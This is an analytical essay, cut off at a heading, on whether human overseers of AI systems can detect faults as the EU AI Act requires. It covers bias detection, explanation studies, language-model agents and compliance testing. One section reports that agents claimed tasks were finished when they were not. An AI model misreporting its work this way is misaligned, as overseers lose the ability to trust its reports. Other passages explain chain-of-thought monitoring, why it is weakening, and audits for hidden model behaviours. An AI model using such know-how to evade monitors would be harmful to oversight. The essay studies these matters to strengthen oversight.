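*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) explains why discrimination is hard to recognise from one case. Someone who sees an official being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how the official treats everyone else. Participants in the paper's studies had a standard that real observers usually lack. They learned a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then flagged decisions that might be biased from a panel of supervisors. Even then, their expectations affected what they flagged. They were more willing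 to suspect bias when a decision fitted the familiar pattern of gender discrimination, and when it denied someone a rise rather than granting one. An overseer who looks for bias by instinct may therefore miss the less familiar kinds.

Suppose a credit model approves 60% of native-born applicants and only 50% of equally creditworthy immigrants. Every refusal comes with a plausible reason, such as a short credit history. By the usual formula, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, someone would need about 390 applications from each group:

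*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 387

A loan officer who handles ten immigrants' applications a week would need nine months of careful counting to detect this fault. A bank with 40 such officers receives enough applications to detect it in a week. Even if its officers are conscientious and well trained, the bank has to look for the fault in its combined records. Gaube and colleagues accordingly assign group fairness to systemic oversight, in which people study results over time. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect changes across groups of patients.

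Langer and colleagues stress that measuring how well people detect unfairness also requires first choosing a standard of fairness. One bank might compare approval rates for all applicants, and another only for those who would have repaid. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* asks whether the deployer's overseer is bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness, and points out that ideas of the right outcome can change over time. If the provider and the bank use different standards, they can disagree about whether the overseer missed an unfair refusal.

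### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues from earlier evidence of this kind that people mostly cannot oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, so a rule that requires oversight does not make a flawed system safe. He writes that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do this (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). He argues that the rule can even do harm, because an agency can point to its human reviewer to justify adopting the system and then "shirk accountability" when something goes wrong.

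*Humanwashing* supports this view by citing an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. But they did better together where people alone had outperformed the AI. Point (a) also doesn't require the combination to beat the better of the two.

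Researchers who are more hopeful about oversight reply that its success depends on conditions that people can design. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues group these conditions into the system's technical design, the individual overseer and the working environment. Langer and colleagues connect similar factors to discriminability and the threshold. Gaube and colleagues ask whether signs of a fault are available in time, whether overseers can detect them, and whether they interpret them correctly. The physicians using the failing heart-sound system had few timely signs of a fault, because nothing on the screen showed how often the system had been right.

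The two sides partly agree. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's warning that oversight can create an illusion of control, and add that organisations can scapegoat individual overseers. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Article 14 also differs, at least on paper, from the policies Green criticises, because it requires oversight to be effective and does not excuse the provider from making the system accurate. The two sides disagree mainly about whether organisations can create the conditions for effective oversight in practice.

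Some experiments suggest that people can notice failures without an alert. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. What they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information both significantly affected how many errors they detected. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task, though the participants were not experts.

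Other sensible measures have failed too. Making physicians answer first did not help them, and bankers and recruiters still followed a system after being told that it discriminated. Training may not do much either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of scientific peer review without AI. In one trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper, and short training packages brought only modest improvements. Green therefore seems right that nobody should assume oversight works just because a competent person is present. Conditions do seem to matter, as the replies argue, but a provider cannot yet predict from the replies which measure will work.

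One measure that follows from the heart-sound experiment is to count disagreements. If a physician who is right 80% of the time answers first, and the physician and the system make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on:

0.8 × (1 − *a*) + 0.2 × *a*

of the recordings, where *a* is the system's accuracy. The disagreement rate is 26% when the system is 90% accurate, 50% when it is 50% accurate and 80% when it is always wrong. A counter on the screen could show that rise without anyone knowing the correct diagnoses. Baum and Laux recommend something similar, a mechanism that brings disagreements between the user's judgment and independent benchmarks into the open. The counter would not reveal errors that the physician and the system share, and recording a first answer for every patient takes time. A hospital could collect first answers for a random sample instead, and send the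 count to someone who does not depend on the software to finish the day's work.

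## Do explanations help people find faults in an opaque model?

In most experiments so far, post-hoc explanations have done little to help users find faults in an opaque model. Explanations of such models are usually post-hoc, which means that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Examples are a heat map on a scan and a list of the features that lowered an applicant's credit score. Specialists who audit a model have an advantage over users, because they can test a suspicion on thousands of cases.

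### Opaque, secret, complex or unfamiliar

People call a model a black box for several reasons, and each has a different remedy. For example, a loan officer may be unable to tell why a credit model refused an applicant.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | The provider withholds a simple scorecard | Disclosing the scorecard |
| Complexity | The model has 400 rules, each easy to read | Time, or software that finds the rules that applied |
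| Lack of training | The model is a published formula, but the officer never learned to read one | A course |
| Opacity | A neural network turns the application into millions of numbers with no obvious meaning | None of the above |

Schnurr's levels of interpretability help to separate complexity from opacity. A person can understand every part of the 400-rule model but cannot hold all of it in mind, whereas even the parts of the neural network mean little to a person. Post-hoc explanations are meant for models like the neural network. A provider that offers them for a secret scorecard could show the scorecard instead.

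### How heat maps and feature lists are made

In the simplest heat map, a pixel's brightness shows its gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A gradient can miss a feature that decided the outcome. Suppose a credit model adds one risk point for every €1,000 by which income falls below €30,000, up to ten points. An applicant who earns €12,000 gets all ten, but a small raise wouldn't change the score, so the gradient for income is zero.

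Integrated gradients, another method, compares the case *x* with a chosen baseline:

importance = (*x* − baseline) × average gradient between the baseline and *x*

Income gets its ten points with a baseline of €30,000 but zero again with a baseline of €20,000, so the explanation depends on a choice the overseer may never see.

LIME, a popular method for any kind of model, builds a simple imitation:

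1. Make many slightly altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Fit a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Present the formula's weights as the explanation.

The weights LIME gives to features describe its imitation of the model, which may work differently from the model itself. Schnurr notes that LIME can give contradictory explanations of the same case, and that a developer can manipulate post-hoc explanations. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the model's output among the features, is generally more stable but takes much more computation.

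Some heat maps barely depend on the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) reset part of a trained network to its untrained state. One family of methods produced maps that did not depend on the parameters in the network's higher layers, so the maps could not reveal faults in those layers.

Even an accurate heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what it detected there. Radiologists may think it shows more than that. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one said that a heat map boosted their confidence "because I can see what it saw". Another wanted the software to explain how it had reached its answer.

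### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

The best-known experiments on explanations date from 2018 to 2023. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the earliest. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same prices from the model, but only some saw its formula, which used either two or eight features of an apartment.

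The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so three bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. Participants who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than those who could not. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's prices, but they followed its good advice no more closely than those who saw no formula.

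Too much information seems to have been the cause. When participants saw a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in the experiment where everyone gave their own estimate first, although answering first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound study. The participants were laypeople and the model was a simple formula, so the results may not carry over to radiologists using a neural network. Still, they suggest that a short warning about an unusual case can be more useful than a full account of the model.

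### Finding bugs and shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest background. When shown backgrounds without animals, the network still labelled 97% of them with the matching animal. Heat maps highlighted the background, so in principle they revealed the fault.

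The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating was 2 or 3 for a model with a shortcut, depending on the type of heat map, and 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most testers noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. They more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions looked wrong.

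Those testers did at least see the shortcut in the pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. They gave 200 participants a similar task and told only one group about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale.

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
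| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less willing to recommend the defective model, but a rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, not a rejection. The only group that rejected the model knew about the shortcuts and used a concept test, which measures how much the output depends on something the user names in advance, such as a striped pattern. Such a test helps a person confirm a suspicion, but Article 14(4)(a) also covers faults that nobody suspected.

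The researchers also tested the methods on hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. Heat maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often also highlighted it when a sound model ignored it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed a model's reliance on a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of the information in explanations. Its results are more hopeful, as some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts by this measure. However, a recruiter or radiologist would still have to notice that information and draw the right conclusion.

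### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment for high-risk systems. In this randomised study, 457 American hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations of the model's output.

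| Help from the AI | Clinicians' accuracy compared with 73.0% without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two percentage points of the loss, but this improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left more than a third of the loss.

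The explanations often contained clues to a model's bias. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Clinicians know that weak bones do not cause pneumonia, but to use this clue they had to infer from a bright patch that the model was estimating the patient's age, and then discount its answer.

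### What newer studies add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with these findings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

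The most positive result comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heat maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading took about 25% less time. But the radiologists had already seen every image by the second reading, which could account for some of both gains. The AI was also nearly always right about where the tumours were, so there were few faults to find. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did not test whether explanations help people find faults, because participants received only correct advice.

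Written explanations can do better when they point to evidence that people can check. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built from relevant passages did not make people rely more on wrong advice than no explanation did. Judging by the statistics in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which describes what appears to be the same experiment, the explanations did not clearly reduce that reliance either. The second paper reports that participants said they used the explanations in 55.5% of cases where the AI was right and 48.1% of cases where it was wrong, although explanations could help most when the AI is wrong.

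A convincing explanation can also make people worse at finding faults. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were more convinced by an explanation of a language model's answer were worse at noticing when the answer was wrong. When participants found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong. A provider that chooses explanations based on customers' preferences could therefore choose the most misleading ones. Some users will not read the explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that, contrary to its initial assumption, participants did not read every explanation in detail.

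### Explanations in the hands of specialists

An auditor does not have to judge a single case in a few minutes. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool for finding shortcuts in models that classify text. Applied to software that shortlists job applicants, it might work like this:

1. The tool proposes a possible shortcut, such as a CV that mentions rowing.
2. It finds applicants who mention rowing but are not well qualified. Suppose the software shortlists 20 of 50.
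3. It compares them with poorly qualified applicants who do not mention rowing. Suppose the software shortlists 40 of 400.
4. If the difference is too large to be chance, the tool changes the mention of rowing in otherwise identical CVs and checks whether the result changes.

A gap between 40% and 10% would be far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The last step matters because rowers might differ from other applicants in some way that the software legitimately takes into account. The auditor needs to know which applicants were well qualified, but not how the software works internally.

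Other specialists look inside the model. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that search a medical model's explanations or internal numbers for unusual behaviour. Such behaviour is often harmless, for example when the model uses a valid sign of a rare disease, so a medical expert has to judge what the search finds. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal numbers into features that people can try to name. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that they have shown promise where the shortcuts are simple or the data are scarce or corrupted, but often fail on unfamiliar data.

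*AuditBench* (2026) compares the two approaches directly, using 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours. An AI agent tried to find these behaviours with various tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that rely only on the model's answers to varied questions. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results, so a provider cannot assume that a good audit tool will help its auditors.

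### Should high-stakes models be interpretable?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can understand from the start. She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

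The philosopher Alex John London disagrees in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019). Doctors already use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that a method works can matter more than explaining how it works.

Many researchers in explainable AI would keep opaque models and improve the tools. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that developing better explanations will take much more work, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest that finding shortcuts may need completely different methods. Schnurr sees potential in post-hoc explanations but wants them tested carefully for each use. He adds that showing a system's uncertainty may sometimes reduce risk more effectively.

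The choice depends partly on the data. Schnurr reports that interpretable models can be fairly accurate on tables, such as a bank's records of income and debts, but have much more trouble with text and video. A bank might therefore lose very little accuracy by following Rudin's proposal, but scan-reading software could miss more tumours.

The apartment experiments are a reason not to expect too much from interpretable models, since people who could see the whole formula corrected its worst price less than people who could not. But a tester who read the formula before the model went on sale could have predicted the mistake from the value assigned to bathrooms. London's position also has a weakness, because validation covers only the conditions tested. The mammography software in Grampian began recalling far more women after a scanner upgrade, which earlier test results could not have shown.

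A simple calculation shows what evidence would help to settle the dispute. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 5% of cases and its overseers catch a fifth of the errors, leaving 4%. An interpretable model that is wrong in 6% of cases would have to let overseers catch a third of its errors to do equally well:

6% × (1 − 1/3) = 4%

This ignores correct outputs that overseers wrongly reverse. Filling in the real numbers would require a trial in which similar overseers use an interpretable model, an opaque model with good performance figures, or an opaque model with explanations. The researchers would plant faults without announcing them, then count the faults caught and the false alarms. If the interpretable model were just as accurate and its faults no harder to catch, London's argument would give little reason to prefer the opaque one. If explanations raised the share of faults caught without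 many more false alarms, the case for better tools would be much stronger.

### Does Article 14(4)(a) require an explanation?

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the Act neither requires explainable-AI methods nor bans opaque systems. In their view, it relies on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight. They analysed the Commission's proposal, which required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. If that wording did not require explanations, the weaker "properly understand" in the final text is unlikely to.

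The rest of the Act supports them. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14(4)(c), on interpreting outputs, mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation, but Schnurr reads this as covering the system's role in the decision rather than how the system reached its output.

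*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses a different requirement, that the overseer must be able to override the system, not merely be present. A radiologist can do that without understanding the model, by checking the scan and rejecting the model's mark. Overriding a ranking of 400 job applicants is harder, because the recruiter has no quick way to see which applicants the tool has misranked.

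A provider may therefore lawfully sell a model whose workings no overseer can follow, provided that overseers can understand its limits and detect its faults by other means. For the ranking tool, those means could be error rates for different kinds of CV and regular checks of rejected applicants. A provider that offered only a list of influential words would be in a weak position, because Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective and the experiments give little reason to think that recruiters could find a bias from such a list. Explanations could become necessary in practice if a serious fault were foreseeable and nothing else would reveal it, but the provider would then need evidence that its explanations reveal it.

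An authority might also ask why a provider chose an opaque model when an interpretable one performed equally well. No article forbids that choice, but Article 14(1) requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them. A provider with no good reason for its choice would find it harder to defend if overseers later missed a fault that anyone could have seen in the interpretable model.

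## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

A language model writes text in reply to text. An agent uses a language model to carry out a series of actions, such as searching the web and sending emails. Article 14(4)(a) is harder to meet for both than for software that gives each case a score or a mark. One example is a recruitment assistant that reads applications and answers recruiters' questions about them. A more advanced version also writes to applicants.

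### Five difficulties in recruitment

Recruiters can ask the assistant anything and paste in any document. The provider may have tested it on CVs and job descriptions, but a recruiter might upload a reference letter and ask whether the applicant would fit into the team. The input specifications are little help with such a request, and the answer might include a guess about the applicant's family plans, which the provider's tests did not cover.

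The provider also has no single accuracy figure to declare. The assistant might copy 98% of employment dates correctly and agree with experienced recruiters on 80% of shortlisting decisions, while there is no agreed way to score its summaries. Separate figures for each expected task are more useful to an overseer than an average, but they don't cover the tasks that recruiters invent.

Errors in fluent text are hard to see. If an applicant wrote "worked in a team of twelve" and the summary reads "led a team of twelve", the sentence looks as sound as the others. A recruiter can find the mistake only by opening the CV, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Punzi and colleagues explain that recruitment software has typically extracted data from a CV, encoded it and scored it in separate stages, but a single request to a language model can cover all three. This makes checking harder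 still, because the column of dates that would reveal problems with two-column CVs may not exist unless the provider asks the model to produce it.

Providers often build assistants on a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. When the supplier updates the model, the assistant's behaviour can change overnight even though the provider has changed nothing. An employer might find that an assistant that shortlisted applicants with career breaks on Monday no longer does so on Tuesday.

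An agent can also act faster than a person can check its actions. If it takes eight actions for each of 300 applicants, it takes 2,400 actions, perhaps within minutes. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds checking each action would need 20 hours. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of going right and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole task goes right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

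### What a supplier must tell the provider

An overseer needs some information that only the model's supplier has. Article 25 has two rules for passing it on, and which one applies depends on how the recruitment tool came about.

Article 25(2) applies when a company takes over the role of provider, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing, where relevant to the new provider's duties. In the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the original provider must also supply enough documentation to assess compliance. The duty to disclose covers only known failures, so an original provider that never tested its chatbot on CVs has no failures with CVs to report. Access for testing may therefore be more useful to the new provider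 than the disclosure.

The original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A company that ignored that sentence would still have all the duties of a provider, but no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to fulfil them.

Article 25(4) applies when a provider builds a high-risk system with another supplier's model, tool or component. The two must have a written agreement covering whatever the provider needs from the supplier to comply fully with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even if they are openly licensed. The makers of a free, open-source program that extracts text from PDF files therefore don't need an agreement, but the supplier of an open general-purpose language model does. Article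 25(4) has no exception for suppliers whose terms rule out high-risk uses. It is unclear whether an authority would enforce it against a supplier if the provider had broken those terms by building the system.

### What closed models leave out

Suppliers of closed models keep their code and data private. Punzi and colleagues examine what information reaches a provider that builds on one. The fuller technical documentation listed in Annex XI of the Act goes only to the AI Office and national authorities. Companies that build on the model get the shorter documentation listed in Annex XII, which gives high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data, but omits the detailed training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. Trade secret protection can narrow it further.

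The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a form with space for known limitations, but the code is voluntary and largely keeps the same division between authorities and customers. The AI Office can also recommend voluntary terms for the agreements under Article 25(4), but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not yet published any, which leaves a small provider to negotiate with a much larger supplier on its own.

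Some of these gaps matter more than others for point (a). Overseers mainly need to know where a system fails, and a provider can learn much of that by testing a closed model from outside. For example, it can measure how the assistant handles Polish CVs without knowing how the supplier trained the model. But only the supplier can tell it when the next update will come, or whether the supplier's tests have already revealed a relevant fault. An agreement that gave the provider a month's notice of each update, with access to the old and new versions side by side, would probably help overseers more than a longer description of the training.

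### Tests after an update and repeated answers

A regression test runs the same cases through a system before and after a change to check whether anything has got worse. The provider of the recruitment assistant could keep 500 applications for which experienced recruiters have agreed on the right decision. If the assistant gets 450 right before an update and 440 after it, the provider can't tell from the totals alone whether the update made it worse, because a fall from 90% to 88% could easily be due to chance.

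Comparing the answers case by case is more informative. If the assistant newly fails on 15 applications and newly succeeds on five, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The provider can then read the 15 new failures and, if most involve career breaks, for example, warn overseers. The comparison still works even though language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because such random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

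The provider can run the test every night in case the supplier changes the model without announcing it. Punzi and colleagues list regression tests as possible evidence of compliance for open models in particular, but a test that needs only the model's answers also works for closed models. They don't report how many faults such tests catch, and any such figure would apply only to the kinds of request in the test set.

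A consistency check runs the same question through the model several times and flags the case if the answers differ. Suppose an unclear CV leads the assistant to misstate an applicant's experience in 30% of runs. Five runs would all be right only 17% of the time and would almost never all be wrong, so the check would flag the CV about 83% of the time.

That calculation works only if the errors are random. If the assistant misreads every two-column CV in the same way, all five answers will agree, as the networks in an ensemble do when they share a mistake. A model that always ranks women lower will also give consistent answers. To find such faults, the provider has to change something that should not matter, such as the applicant's name or the layout of the CV, and see whether the answer changes. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one.

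### Automated review and visible reasoning

Since nobody can read 2,400 actions in time, a provider may use a second model to review the first model's work and pass doubtful cases to a person. The second model can examine only the outputs and actions, or it can also read the chain of thought, the working that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at finding misbehaviour than examining actions and outputs alone.

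The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores performance as:

score = sensitivity × (1 − false alarm rate)

A reviewer that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero. But two reviewers with the same score can create very different amounts of work for an overseer. Suppose ten of 1,000 CV summaries are wrong. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% scores 0.72, and raises eight correct flags and 99 false ones. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 72% and no false alarms also scores 0.72, but raises about seven flags, all correct. A provider should therefore give overseers both rates as well as the score.

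Evidence about misbehaviour may also not apply to ordinary mistakes. A model's reasoning may mention a shortcut it takes on purpose, but it won't flag a mistake the model hasn't detected, such as misreading "worked in" as "led". The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, includes mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect. It adds that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

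*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's visible reasoning as a useful but fragile aid to monitoring and recommends using it alongside other safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI still found that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which it considered good news for monitoring. By December, however, several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

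One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its working. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for mathematics. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while the hardest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved would take the student about 40 minutes. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. These figures do not translate directly to recruitment, but a model may well be able to compare two CVs with little visible reasoning.

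The causes of this trend suggest that it will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without visible reasoning. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. The paper concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between better text prediction and lower monitorability. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was also less revealing than that of earlier models.

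Developers may be able to counteract some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This helped in all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. But the provider of a recruitment assistant cannot apply such training to a closed model. If its reviewer depends on visible reasoning, the regression tests should include the reviewer, because an update could make the reasoning less informative without changing the shortlists.

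### Setting rules before the agent acts

The September 2026 paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent's actions. The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For a recruitment agent, they might be:

- **Purpose:** propose 80 applicants for interview.
- **Limits:** invite applicants, but never contact their current employers.
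- **Considerations:** do not treat a career break as a weakness.
- **Reasons to stop and ask:** more than half of the profiles lack dates.

The agent then works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. So only the rules and any trial runs come before the agent acts, although the paper calls the approach anticipatory.

The paper links inspectability to point (a). The records must let a person compare a whole series of actions with the agenda, and they must be manageable in volume, so a million justifications that only a machine could read would not be enough. On this reading, "unexpected performance" includes patterns that no single action reveals. The paper's example is an agent that manages a researcher's diary and has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but ends up turning away mostly students. This reading is sensible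 because discrimination in lending or hiring also tends to show only across many decisions.

Rules and later inspection cannot fully replace monitoring, and the paper presents them as a complement to it. A rule prevents only the faults its author thought of, whereas point (a) expressly covers unexpected ones. Inspection may also come too late. If the link to the stored CVs breaks at 9 a.m. and the agent rejects 60 applicants an hour, an inspection at 5 p.m. will find 480 rejections.

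An automatic stop after 40 rejections in a row would limit the damage to 40 people. If the agent normally rejects four in five applicants, independently of one another, chance alone would trigger the stop only about three times a year. But such a stop is itself monitoring during operation, in which software counts the rejections and a person takes over when the stop is triggered.

Inspection is more useful when the harmful step can be delayed. If the agent drafts rejections during the day and sends them only after a recruiter has checked them for patterns the next morning, nobody has to watch that step live, though the employer loses a day. This would not work for an agent that interviews applicants by telephone, because it cannot take back a discriminatory question.

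Inspection also depends on accurate records. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. An overseer should therefore compare an agent's report with records that the agent did not write. For example, if the agent reports sending 80 invitations but the mail server shows 74, six applicants have not been sent one.

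The paper concedes that current agents do not appear to meet its conditions. It argues that deployers should wait if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires those conditions, but leaves open whether deploying the agent anyway would breach Article 14. Its analysis covers only a single person in charge, not an institution or several people who share the role, so it does not yet fit most employers. The paper also leaves open whether an employer that writes a detailed agenda modifies the system substantially enough to become its provider under Article 25.

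## How could a provider show that overseers can do this?

The Act requires effective oversight but prescribes no test for it, so each provider has to decide what evidence to collect. A provider could complete a checklist of what it has done to support overseers, or run a trial in which typical overseers try to find planted faults. A checklist costs much less, but only a trial measures whether overseers find faults.

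### Who examines the evidence?

For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the provider examines the evidence before the system goes on sale. Under Article 43, the provider of an applicant-ranking tool does its own assessment of the tool and declares that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must then keep the technical documentation for ten years. Annex IV requires that documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, but lets the provider choose the method.

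Biometric systems are the main exception within Annex III. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission, and neither yet exists for oversight. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has authorised to assess products. High-risk AI in Annex I products also gets an outside assessor, because under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, such AI is high-risk by the product route only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. For example, an outside body will examine scan-reading software that is high-risk by this route before hospitals can buy it.

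A market surveillance authority may later examine any of these systems, often because something has gone wrong. It can demand the documentation and evaluate the system. The authority may already know which fault the overseers missed, so the provider will want to show what it did to help them notice such faults. Evidence gathered before the sale is more convincing than an explanation written afterwards. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that in hindsight a provider could defend any oversight arrangement as the best possible one.

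Article 9 gives an authority some basis for expecting a trial with overseers. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to ensure through testing that the systems comply with the requirements in the same section, which include Article 14. It is hard to show that people can oversee a system effectively without observing anyone try, although a provider could argue that Article 9 requires testing only the software.

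### Official guidance so far

The European Commission has promised guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems but had not published them by December 2026. Such guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's separate draft on classification treats a system's intended purpose as important for judging compliance as well as for classification. So if a provider's sales materials recommend the ranking tool for every kind of job, evidence from recruiters who fill office jobs covers only part of its intended purpose.

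Spain's national guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) offers practical recommendations for use until European standards are ready. The version of 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update it once the Omnibus was approved, so a provider should check that it has the latest version.

The planned European standard on oversight is still a draft, which was open for comment until 7 October 2026. The contents list in the edition from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a heading for testing automation bias but none for testing whether overseers detect faults.

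In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor judges oversight by its effect on outcomes, which supports using trials rather than checklists. This view could be somewhat influential because the Supervisor is also the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions. But the paper does not set a minimum standard for private providers to meet.

### What a checklist can prove

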